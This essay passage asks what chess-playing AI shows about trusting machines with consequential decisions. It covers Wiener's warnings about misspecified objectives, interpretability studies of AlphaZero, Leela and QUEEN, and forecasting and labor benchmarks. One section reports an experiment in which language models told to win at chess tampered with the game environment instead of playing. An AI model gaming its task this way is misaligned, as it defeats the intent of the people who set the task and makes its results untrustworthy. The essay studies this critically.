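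| Fixed rules | Yes | No: laws and policing change | Partly: biology is stable, but tumours become resistant | No: opponents adapt |
| Fast feedback | Within hours | After months, and only for those released | Often after years, and only for the treatment given | Soon for the target, much later for the consequences |
| Endless practice | Yes | No: only past cases | No: trials need patients | No: only exercises and simulations |
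| Bounded losses | A lost game | A serious crime, or months in jail for a harmless person | The patient's life | No clear limit |

An agreed objective matters most, because without one nobody can say which decision is best. Suppose one cancer treatment gives a patient 20 months in good health and 10 in poor health, and a gentler one gives 22 good months and 2 poor ones. If a month in poor health is worth a fraction w of a good month, the treatments are worth 20 + 10w and 22 + 2w good months. The harsher treatment is therefore better if w is above 0.25, and the gentler one is better if w is below it. A machine might estimate the months better than any doctor, but it could not determine this patient's w by search.

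Even chess has an agreed objective only when both players are trying to win. A teacher might play a weaker move to keep a child interested, and an engine that always found the best move would be a poor substitute. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued more generally that the rules of a game settle what counts as winning, but success in many other activities depends on people's judgement, which is hard to reduce to formal rules. His example was translation, where a small error could have serious consequences if a government acted on it.

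Perfect information matters less than it seems. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. Poker still has a clear objective, fixed rules and unlimited practice, so a program can learn from millions of hands how to act without knowing what its opponents hold.

Past experience can mislead when the rules change. If a court starts texting defendants reminders of their hearings, fewer will forget to come. A program that learned from earlier cases will then overestimate the risk of releasing defendants, even if it was accurate the year before.

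Feedback from bail decisions is incomplete as well as slow. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court or commit a crime. Nobody knows what the other 30 would have done, so if all 100 had been released, the total could have been anywhere from 14 to 44. A chess player can go back to the same position and try the other move. Doctors can't do this with a patient, but they can partly make up for it by assigning patients to treatments at random and comparing the groups. A court that released defendants at random would put the public at risk.

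Practice is easy in chess because a machine can practise by playing real games. AlphaZero's games against itself followed the same rules as its games against Stockfish. A simulated war or patient behaves as its programmers think a real one would, so a machine that practises on the simulation also learns the programmers' mistakes.

Finally, the worst outcome of a chess game is a loss, so a few terrible blunders in a thousand games hardly matter, and an average such as a rating describes a player well. If each blunder could start a war, a system's average performance would be a poor measure of whether it was safe to use.

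Kasparov did not think these differences would keep machines out of other fields. He argued that older machines needed clear rules because people had to program them with rules and evaluation factors. A translation program, by contrast, learns from enormous numbers of examples and does not need an explanation of why a sentence is correct. He was right about translation, as language models have shown. But learning from examples requires examples with good answers. People had already translated a vast amount of text, but no comparable set of examples exists for decisions about nuclear war.

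### When experts deserve trust

Human experts also have to make decisions without most of what chess supplies. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) considered when their intuition deserves trust in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. They came to the subject from opposite sides. Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements were often excellent, while Kahneman had studied people who were far more confident than accurate. They agreed on two conditions:

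- The situation must be regular enough for the signs an expert can observe to be reliable guides to what will happen.
- The expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn what those signs mean.

Confidence is not on the list, because people can feel sure of a judgement whether or not they have had the chance to learn.

Chess meets both conditions, for grandmasters as well as for AlphaZero. A cancer specialist can learn to predict how a tumour will respond to a drug, because scans show the result within weeks or months, but needs clinical trials to learn whether the drug prolongs life. Bail decisions have some regularities, since people who have missed court before are more likely to miss it again. But a judge may never hear how a released defendant behaved, and cannot learn what a detained one would have done if released. Nuclear war meets neither condition.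 As Wiener observed, nobody has fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so there are no experts.

These conditions make it hard to argue that a decision should go to a person simply because it is unlike chess. Kahneman and Klein noted that simple statistical formulas often outperform experts where the regularities are weak, because a formula, unlike a person, always gives the same answer to the same case. A program can also learn from the records of thousands of judges, while each judge learns mainly from their own cases. The differences between chess and bail show that success at chess is no evidence of success at bail, but they don't settle whether a judge or a machine would make better bail decisions.

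### Dubarle's governing machine

People were already imagining a move from chess to government in 1948, when hardly any computers existed. In December of that year, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* for Le Monde. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, a history of the review, calls it one of the first articles in the general press about the new computers. Dubarle listed several machines that handled information, including reading machines for the blind, devices for aiming anti-aircraft guns and chess machines. He then imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather information about production, markets and public opinion, predict what was likely to happen, and find the best decision for the state.

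Wiener translated a long extract from Dubarle in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Dubarle took chess machines as evidence that a machine could find the most favourable decision, at least within limits, and he thought government resembled a game in which the state would be the best-informed player. But he saw an obstacle in the rules of human affairs, which, unlike those of chess, are incomplete and change as people react to what has happened. He cited the 1948 American election, in which the Gallup poll had predicted the wrong winner.

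Dubarle thought such a game could be stable enough for a machine to manage only if most people stayed ignorant while a skilled player exploited them, or if they agreed to leave their decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that produced "statistical happiness" through deliberate injustice. He therefore objected both that the machine would predict badly and that a government relying on one would have a reason to make its citizens more predictable.

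No state has handed its policy over to a single machine. Triclot argues, however, that a version of Dubarle's idea without its frightening side became one of the main ways the French understood computers, as tools for managing organisations rationally. Governments now use programs for many separate decisions, from choosing which tax returns to inspect to estimating the risk of releasing a defendant. The obstacle Dubarle identified remains. If a tax office's program starts to flag a certain kind of deduction, dishonest taxpayers will switch to another.

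Wiener thought the governing machine was far too crude to seize power. He was more worried that some people would use such machines to control others. Shannon had suggested that a chess machine might lead to one that evaluated military situations, and Wiener warned readers not to think Shannon was "talking lightly".

### Winning on points

Ten years later Wiener explained exactly how such a machine could go wrong. His argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) runs roughly as follows:

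1. Armies may use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons.
2. A learning machine needs experience, but enough experience of real nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity.
3. So the machine will have to learn from war games.
4. A machine that learns from a game learns to win by the rules of that game.
5. If those rules differ from what a country really wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything the country cares about, including its survival.

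For example, a hypothetical war game awards one point for each enemy base destroyed and subtracts one for each base lost. Its designers were interested in bases, so cities do not affect the score.

| Plan | Enemy bases destroyed | Own bases lost | Own cities lost | Score in the game | Score if each city counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited strike | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −97 |
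| All-out strike | 20 | 8 | 30 | 12 | −2,988 |

The machine chooses the all-out strike, which scores 12 points and destroys 30 of its own country's cities. It has worked properly and played the game correctly. A less capable machine that failed to find this plan would have done less damage.

Wiener later wrote that such a machine would seek victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless its programmers had made survival part of the definition of victory. The example suggests that they would also have to give survival the right weight. If each city counts as one point, the three plans score 0, 2 and −18, and the machine chooses the limited strike, which trades a city for a small advantage in bases. It holds back only if a city counts for more than three points.

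The machine could also fail with a perfect objective. Suppose each city counts as 100 points, but the designers wrongly assume that an all-out strike would leave the enemy unable to retaliate. In the simulation, no cities are lost, so the plan scores at least 12 and the machine chooses it again. More practice would not help, since every practice war would contain the same mistake. Wiener thought such mistakes likely, because officers and weapons makers had an interest in believing that a country could survive a nuclear war.

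Wiener compared these machines to the magic in old stories, which gives people what they ask for rather than what they want. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. His industrial example was a bottle factory instructed to maximise production, which might bankrupt its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles that nobody would buy. People usually avoid such results by checking their progress and changing course, but they cannot if the machine acts too fast for them or shows no result until the end. He also did not think safety devices would be enough, because engineers can design them only for dangers they have already recognised.

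As far as anyone knows, no government has taken Step 1 and let a learning machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But the rest of the argument applies wherever a machine pursues a measurable substitute for what people want, not only to nuclear war. Quanta Magazine describes a researcher who was suspicious of an image-classifying program's excellent results. The program turned out to be using the time each file took to open, because the different kinds of image were in different databases. It was doing well by its own measure of success but had learned nothing about the pictures.

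### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written the best-known learning program of the time, which played checkers. Wiener cited such programs as evidence that machines could go beyond their makers, since after 10 to 20 hours of training they could beat the person who had programmed them. He exaggerated when he concluded that they were no longer under their makers' "completely effective control". Samuel could not foresee every move, but the program only played checkers, and he could switch it off whenever he liked.

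Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that unless it breaks down, it produces only what people have put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel may well have been right that a checkers program has no will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on a machine having one. The machine in the war-game example has no wishes, and it destroys 30 cities because it follows its instructions exactly. Samuel's obedient machine is close to the magic Wiener described, which grants wishes literally. Samuel and Wiener disagreed about whether obedience makes a machine safe, which it does only if the instructions are right.

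The claim that a machine's output contains only what people put in can mean two things. If it means that a program's behaviour follows from its code, its data and any random numbers it uses, it is true of AlphaZero as well. If it means that the programmers already know or intend what the program will do, AlphaZero is a counterexample, because nobody gave it the strategies it used to beat Stockfish. Only the second meaning would reassure someone deciding whether to rely on a machine.

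Samuel did not change his mind. In 1962 he described artificial intelligence as "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and said events had shown these fears to be largely unjustified. He also thought it wrong to blame computers for human failings. Up to 1981 he had a good case, since computers had done a great deal of good and had not caused a war. But few of them had made the kind of decision Wiener had in mind. Wiener didn't blame the machines either. In an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" in people who did not understand what machines could and could not do.

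### Machines that were told to win

A 2025 chess experiment produced an example of Wiener's problem. Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, asked language models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. They reported in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some reasoning models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. Other models did so only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

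Deep Blue could never have done this, because its only possible outputs were legal moves. Wiener anticipated the difference in 1950, when he distinguished constraints, which a machine cannot break, from preferences, which learning can change. If the rules of chess were not built into a learning machine as constraints, he wrote, it might turn without notice into a machine that did "a totally different task". The language models had only learned about the rules from text, and they could do other things on the computer.

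The experiment does not show how often models cheat in ordinary use. The engine was so strong that honest play had almost no chance of winning, and a person might also have wondered whether the task was really a puzzle about the computer. Still, most people who ask for a win at chess mean a win by the rules and would not think to say so. Important decisions involve many more of these unstated conditions. A hospital manager who asks a system to shorten waiting times does not expect to have to tell it not to delete patients from the list.

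The result also counts against Samuel's claim that a machine's apparent intentions come from its programmer. The researchers had asked the models to win, and the models' developers had not specified tampering as a way to do so. Later training may make such behaviour rarer, but a model's skill at chess would not show whether that training had worked.

### Measuring the work itself

The case for relying on machines is stronger today than the one Smith rejected, because it does not have to start from chess. Researchers can test a machine on the work people want done and compare its results with those of professionals, so the argument does not need the hidden premise about how people do that work. If a system forecasts events as well as experts do, that is a reason to use its forecasts, whether or not the system is intelligent.

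Forecasting contests are a good test because they concern real events, which have no fixed rules and about which nobody has perfect information. The contests do have an agreed objective, an accurate probability. A common scoring method gives a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Exaggeration raises the expected penalty. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says so can expect an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who says it is certain to happen can expect 0.30.

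In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won it before. Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). The spring 2026 round was similarly close, but a year before that the professionals had led by 20 points.

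These results are much better evidence than a chess victory that machines can help with decisions such as whether to sell a stock. But contest questions need clear answers that arrive fairly soon, so the results are weaker evidence about forecasts of rare disasters or consequences decades away. A forecast is also only part of a decision. Suppose a program correctly puts the chance that a defendant will commit a serious crime if released at 20 percent. Detention then carries an 80 percent chance of jailing someone harmless, and the court still has to decide how much each mistake matters. If it considers the crime three times as bad as the needless detention, it should release the defendant, since 0.2 × 3 is less than 0.8. If it considers the crime five times as bad, it should detain the defendant, since 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8.

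The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had done for pay. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), measured how often an agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21 percent.

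The objection that machines can only play games, which someone might have raised in 2019, no longer holds. Freelance projects have no list of legal moves, and success depends on whether the work meets a client's needs. But as in chess, mistakes usually do little harm. A client can review a finished project and reject it, so an agent can be useful even if its work falls short of the professional standard more often than not. By contrast, a court must decide whether to release a defendant before it can see the consequences, and a general cannot undo a missile strike.

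## What it means to understand a chess machine

Smith complained that people cannot catch a computer's mistakes if they do not know how it reached its answer. But knowing how a machine reached an answer can mean at least four things:

- knowing the general procedure that turns a position into a move
- being able to trace one decision, through steps a person can follow, to the move that came out
- knowing what a trained network has learned, for instance whether any of its numbers keep track of king safety
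- having reasons in words, like those a teacher gives a pupil

People can have one of these without the others. The table shows what builders and researchers have for three kinds of machine.

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero | A general language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General procedure | Yes, in full | Yes, in full | Yes in outline, though companies keep many details secret |
| Trace of one decision | Yes, in summary | Only as far as the network's scores | No |
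| What it has learned | Little to find out, since people wrote nearly all of it | In part | In small part |
| Reasons in words | None | None | Plenty, but they may not be what produced the answer |

Suppose Deep Blue and AlphaZero choose the same rook move. Deep Blue's builders could follow the predicted line of play and work out what contributed to the score at the end, such as half the value of an open file. AlphaZero's builders could also follow the lines that its search tried most often, but the score at the end of each is a single number, perhaps +0.2, from a network with millions of adjustable settings. AlphaZero is therefore an opaque system, meaning that people cannot trace its individual outputs to reasons they can follow, even though its general procedure fits on a few pages.

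A chess master could understand a summary of Deep Blue's computations, with the main moves, their scores and the expected replies, but would have to take the rest on trust. Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, and reading them at one per second would take more than 700 years. McDermott therefore went too far when he wrote that a log of the computations was perfectly intelligible to chess masters. He thought this was why IBM would not give Kasparov the logs during the match, since reading them would have been like bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants.

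### Knowing the rules without knowing the move

Deep Blue's builders knew the rules it followed, but they could not tell what it would play in a difficult position without running it. The program determined its moves, but the only general way to get from the program to a move was to do the calculation. Similarly, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the starting position, but nobody knows the answer, even though every beginner knows the rules.

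The builders could not always predict the machine's moves. If they could, they would have been able to play as well as it did, and none of them was anywhere near Kasparov's strength. Hsu made a related point in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*. Asked whether the machine's strategies were a kind of emergent intelligence, he answered that people who don't know how to find something can still find it by searching a large enough space.

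Explaining a move afterwards was much easier than predicting it. In the second game of the 1997 match, most people expected Deep Blue to win material with a queen move, but it moved its bishop to e4. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, the program spent about 15 minutes on the move, five times its normal allowance. As it searched deeper, the queen move's score fell because Kasparov would get good play in return for the material. The bishop move kept the gain without giving him that play. An ordinary search explains the whole decision, although nobody had foreseen it.

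The builders' knowledge was also incomplete. They knew the rules they had meant to write, but for over a month before the match the machine had occasionally not followed them.

### What Kasparov read into the moves

Near the end of the first game, in a losing position, Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 and lost at once. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said in a radio programme, Foo (2014), *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game when, at the last second, a bug made it play a random one. The forum user BB+, in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, quotes a similar account from Hsu's book about the match. Hsu writes that the search had settled on a different rook move and that the same bug had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game. He adds that a colleague finally fixed the bug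 that night.

According to a popular story, this bug won the match for the machine. Kasparov supposedly could not explain the rook move, decided that the machine must be calculating extraordinarily deeply, and lost his nerve in the next game. The writer Nate Silver, quoted in Boyd's University of Houston radio essay, argued that Kasparov took the odd move for "a sign of superior intelligence".

The bug is well supported, since two of the builders give consistent accounts of it, but the claim that it affected Kasparov is not. Campbell presented that claim as his own theory and said he did not know whether it was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. Kasparov had some reason to deny it, but Campbell could only guess at what Kasparov had been thinking. Later versions are even less reliable. TIME places the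 glitch in the second game, as the move that made Kasparov suspect cheating, whereas the builders place it in the first.

There is much better evidence that Kasparov misread the second game. During the match he suggested that people were choosing the machine's moves. A week after the match he wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" and that IBM might deserve a Nobel Prize. Both explanations attributed the bishop move to a humanlike mind, either a hidden grandmaster's or the machine's. He said he knew how computers played, and could not see how one that found such a move could also overlook an easy draw. But the depth of the search explains both, because the machine searched far enough to find the consequences of the bishop move but not quite far enough to find the draw.

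Kasparov did know the general procedure, but it misled him because his expectations came from weaker machines. Fry, in *How Did A Computer Beat A Chess Grandmaster?*, quotes him admitting in writing, many years later, that he had assumed moves that were surprising for a computer "were also objectively strong moves". Greengard similarly explained why Kasparov resigned a drawn position. Against a person, he said, Kasparov would have tried for the draw in case his opponent had miscalculated, but he gave the computer the benefit of the doubt.

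Fry makes a mistake like Kasparov's. She reports that IBM's engineers sometimes had Deep Blue delay announcing a move it had already chosen, so that it seemed to be struggling, and concludes that the machine had to understand Kasparov as a human being. If the engineers did this, the delays show their understanding of Kasparov rather than the machine's.

### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

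AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and what it learned is spread across the parameters of its neural network. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched the network for ideas that human players use.

The network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers. The researchers took concepts such as mobility and king safety from the handwritten evaluation function of an older version of Stockfish, and added 116 of their own. A simple one is whether the player to move still has both bishops. For each concept and each layer, they trained a probe, a formula that estimates the concept from a weighted sum of the layer's numbers. They kept the probe simple so that it could compute little about chess on its own, and they left the network unchanged.

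For concepts with a numerical value, they scored the probe on positions it had not seen by

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. If the concept's values typically lie 2 points from their average and the probe's estimates are typically wrong by 1 point, the score is 1 − 1²/2², or 0.75.

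A probe might succeed because the answer is obvious from the board, so the researchers also tried probes on the raw position and on a network with random settings. Many concepts were hard to read from either but became much easier to read from the network as it trained. The largest change came after about 32,000 of the million training steps. A longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that from the tenth layer of the trained network a probe could estimate Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. Material predicted AlphaZero's judgements early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

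The researchers also examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was least accurate. In all 12 where the estimate favoured White too much, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search plays them out first, but AlphaZero's network seems to account for them itself.

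Some concepts hardly showed up, especially ones about pawns, though the simple probes may have missed information spread over many numbers. A more basic limitation is that a probe finds a correlation, so the network may be tracking something that merely accompanies the concept. A probe for king safety, for example, might respond to unmoved pawns in front of the king. Since the two usually go together in human games, testing the probe on more human games would not separate them. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a network could contain a concept without using it to choose moves.

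### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A search for human concepts cannot find ideas that people have never had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore started from AlphaZero's own choices. Its search considers many lines of play, prefers one and rejects others. The researchers looked for a list of weights v for which

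v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for a layer's numbers along the preferred line, z⁻ for the numbers along a rejected one, and the dot for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Such a v picks out something that is more present in the line AlphaZero prefers. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

Many of these candidate concepts would be familiar or useless, so the researchers kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in grandmasters' games, and if studying examples of it helped another AI program play similar positions.

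They then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700. Each player solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint) gives the results as percentages, which work out to the following numbers of correct answers.

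| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they gave 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. That is a large gain for players of this standard, but the study is weak evidence that they learned the concepts. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, so the second set may have been easier. The fourth player also improved by just one puzzle. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, but the players often mentioned that move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

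In one example, White is ready to attack the black king, and most players would continue by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying, and described this one roughly as manoeuvres that span the whole board. The grandmasters had to learn from examples, much as people learn to recognise a painter's style. A person can therefore learn part of what a network has learned without being able to put it into words.

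In the preprint, the researchers also took familiar strategic themes, found the weights for each, and pushed the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction given by those weights. The network then solved more puzzles on the same theme. This shows that those internal numbers could affect its choice of move, whereas a probe alone can show only a correlation.

### Looking ahead inside Leela

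*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses interventions of this kind as its main evidence. It studies a network from Leela Chess Zero with search switched off, so the network must choose a move in one pass. The network still plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The paper tests whether it relies only on rules of thumb about the current position or also works out future moves internally.

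Researchers testing whether the chess network Leela looks ahead began with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Leela keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. If Leela looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should help it choose the knight move, even though no piece will move to h4 until White's next turn.

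To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the numbers for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this lowered the probability Leela gave the right move, those numbers had contributed to that probability. Copying the numbers for the square of the third ply (h4 in the example) in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Apart from squares directly involved in the first move or the alteration, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55, which would lower the same probability to about 37 percent.

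The researchers also found a part of the network that often carries information from the third ply's square back to the first ply's square. Setting one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the third ply from Leela's internal numbers with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random settings.

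Together these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult tactical positions. They provide little evidence about ordinary positions, because the researchers chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move than when it landed on the same square, as in the capture of a sacrificed piece. Jenner and colleagues did not work out Leela's full method or test whether it compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers more than one line and can process information up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

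"Without search" therefore describes the program around a network better than what happens inside it. The network that Google DeepMind published in 2024 has a similar design and strength, so it too may look ahead internally. But knowing that a network can look ahead is not enough to predict its moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the same tests to another set of puzzles and concludes that Leela's learned preferences can override its look-ahead.

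### How QUEEN learned to explain its moves

None of these studies produced a machine that could tell a player why it had moved. QUEEN, a small model from Princeton, is an attempt to build one. Bhaskar and colleagues rate it at 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the median grandmaster there. They built it in four stages:

1. They took a Leela network, which plays well but produces no text, and a small language model that writes well but knew little chess. Between them they added a bridge that lets the language model draw on the numbers in Leela's layers as it writes each word.
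2. They trained the bridge on questions that a computer could check. The first asked which piece stood on a square, and later ones asked which moves or captures were possible, both in the current position and after as many as eight further moves. QUEEN answered 96 percent of the hardest kind correctly.
3. To teach it the form of an explanation, they had GPT-5.6-Sol analyse 15,000 positions and kept about 8,600 of the analyses, dropping those whose recommended move was illegal or a clear mistake. After this stage the model had a rating of 1782.
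4. They improved it over seven rounds in which it learned from its own analyses of later positions.

The rounds work somewhat like AlphaZero's training, with text added. QUEEN analyses a position and suggests three moves. The training program plays each move on the board, and QUEEN analyses the three new positions. A second language model then merges these analyses into one explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trains on it. In effect, QUEEN learns to write immediately what it would have found by looking one move further ahead. Stockfish supplies a good move when all three suggestions are bad, and helps to filter out merged explanations whose predicted play is worse than that of the original analysis.

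The second language model has to explain a move already chosen by comparing numbers. Each new position has a numerical evaluation from the opponent's point of view, and the move that leads to the lowest evaluation is chosen, as in minimax. If the three moves leave the opponent at −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns, the first is best. The instructions forbid the language model to choose another move, even if the written analysis makes one sound better.

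After training, QUEEN gives an analysis in prose, a best move, the moves it expects to follow, and a score. Bhaskar and colleagues tested it on 1,000 tactical puzzles. Its first move was sound 92 percent of the time, and its whole predicted line was free of mistakes 69 percent of the time, slightly more often than the lines of Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol. The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the prose from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 3.51 for the lines it discussed, the same as GPT-5.6-Sol, but 2.76 for its use of chess ideas, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol was grading its own prose in that comparison, but Gemini-3.1-Pro also scored higher than QUEEN, with 3.30.

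### A cause or only a justification

A justification gives good reasons for a move, while a cause is whatever made the player choose it. A beginner who moves a rook by accident may notice afterwards that the move stops a threat. That reason justifies the move but did not cause it. Kasparov's team could likewise have come up with reasons for Deep Blue's rook move to d1, though a bug caused it.

QUEEN's tests mostly measure justification. A predicted line without mistakes shows that the move works, regardless of who wrote the line or why. A player who wants to know whether a move is good can check the line on a board and may need nothing more. But predicting how the machine will behave in a different position requires knowing what caused it to choose the move.

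Bhaskar and colleagues recognised part of the problem. To rule out that QUEEN simply copies Leela's choice and adds an explanation afterwards, they tested it on 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. It chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them. QUEEN therefore does not copy Leela exactly, but an imperfect copy would also often differ from Leela in such positions. Even if QUEEN makes its own choices, it might make them without words and explain them later.

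One of QUEEN's published explanations shows how loosely its explanations can be connected to its moves. QUEEN recommends moving the queen to c2 and describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", but no knight starts on f8. The recommendation may well be right, since another version of QUEEN, trained on different explanations, chose the same move, but QUEEN did not need an accurate description of the board to choose it.

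That other version shows that the gap can exist even without a language model. To produce its first training texts, a program searched for good moves, using Stockfish's neural network to score positions. It then described the moves with sentence templates based on handwritten features such as mobility and king safety. Every sentence could be true of the position even though the program had not used those features to choose the move.

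People have the same problem to some degree. McDermott argued that introspection is a poor guide to how people think, and a grandmaster who explains a move may also be justifying it rather than describing how they found it. The gap between explanations and actual reasoning may be widening for general language models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

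Researchers could look for the cause of QUEEN's moves by intervening, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela. They could stop QUEEN partway through an explanation, replace one of its claims with the opposite, and see whether it recommended a different move. If it recommended the same move no matter which claims they reversed, those claims would not be its reason for choosing the move. The order of QUEEN's explanations already limits what such a test could find. In the printed example, QUEEN names the queen move at the start of its second paragraph, before comparing it with the alternatives, so the written comparison cannot have led it to name that move.

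## Whether trust needs understanding or a tested record

A chess player can profit from QUEEN's moves without knowing what caused them, because its rating shows how good they usually are. People disagree about whether the same holds for a program that reads scans or estimates how risky a defendant is. Those who think trust requires understanding argue roughly as follows:

1. An opaque system can make mistakes that its past results do not reveal.
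2. People can catch such mistakes in time only if they can follow how the system reaches its answers.
3. In important decisions, these mistakes do serious harm.
4. So people should not rely on opaque systems for important decisions.

Their opponents begin with what makes a belief reasonable:

1. It is reasonable to believe a result if there is good evidence that whatever produced it is usually right.
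2. Tests can supply this evidence even if nobody can follow how the system works.
3. So it can be reasonable to trust an opaque system.

"Understanding" here mostly means being able to trace a particular answer to its reasons, since builders usually know the general procedure. The two sides disagree mainly about which mistakes testing can catch.

### Smith's random numbers

Gary Smith illustrated the danger of opaque systems in his Oxford University Press article with data on 1,000 invented people, half of whom had had heart attacks. He used a random number generator to set how much each person spent in 100 categories. By chance, the people without heart attacks spent more on small appliances and household paper products. Smith wrote that a person would scoff at the idea that these purchases prevent heart attacks, but a computer would treat the link as meaningful. If the algorithm is hidden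 inside a black box, people can't see the link and reject it.

Coincidences like these are almost certain. Suppose a program compares the two groups in each category and reports a link whenever a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. With 100 meaningless categories, it will report 100 × 0.05 = 5 false links on average. The chance that it reports at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. Smith reported two links and did not say what threshold he used.

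However, someone who knew nothing about hearts or appliances could expose the false links by collecting data on another 1,000 people and testing only the links the program had reported. Each false link again has a 5 percent chance of passing, so of the original five, 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 would pass on average. If a link also had to run in the same direction as before, the average would fall to 0.125. A strong real link would usually pass both tests.

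Scoffing is a less reliable filter, because people are good at explaining coincidences. Someone who saw Smith's result might reason that people who buy kitchen appliances cook at home and eat better. People also scoff at true findings. In the 1840s many doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that handwashing prevented deaths from childbed fever, partly because he could not explain it in terms they accepted.

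Smith's business example also supports testing. A company tried several background colours for its web page in nearly 100 countries and concluded that British customers would buy more if their page were teal instead of blue. It changed the colour, and sales fell. A second trial on a small share of British customers would probably have revealed the mistake at much lower cost.

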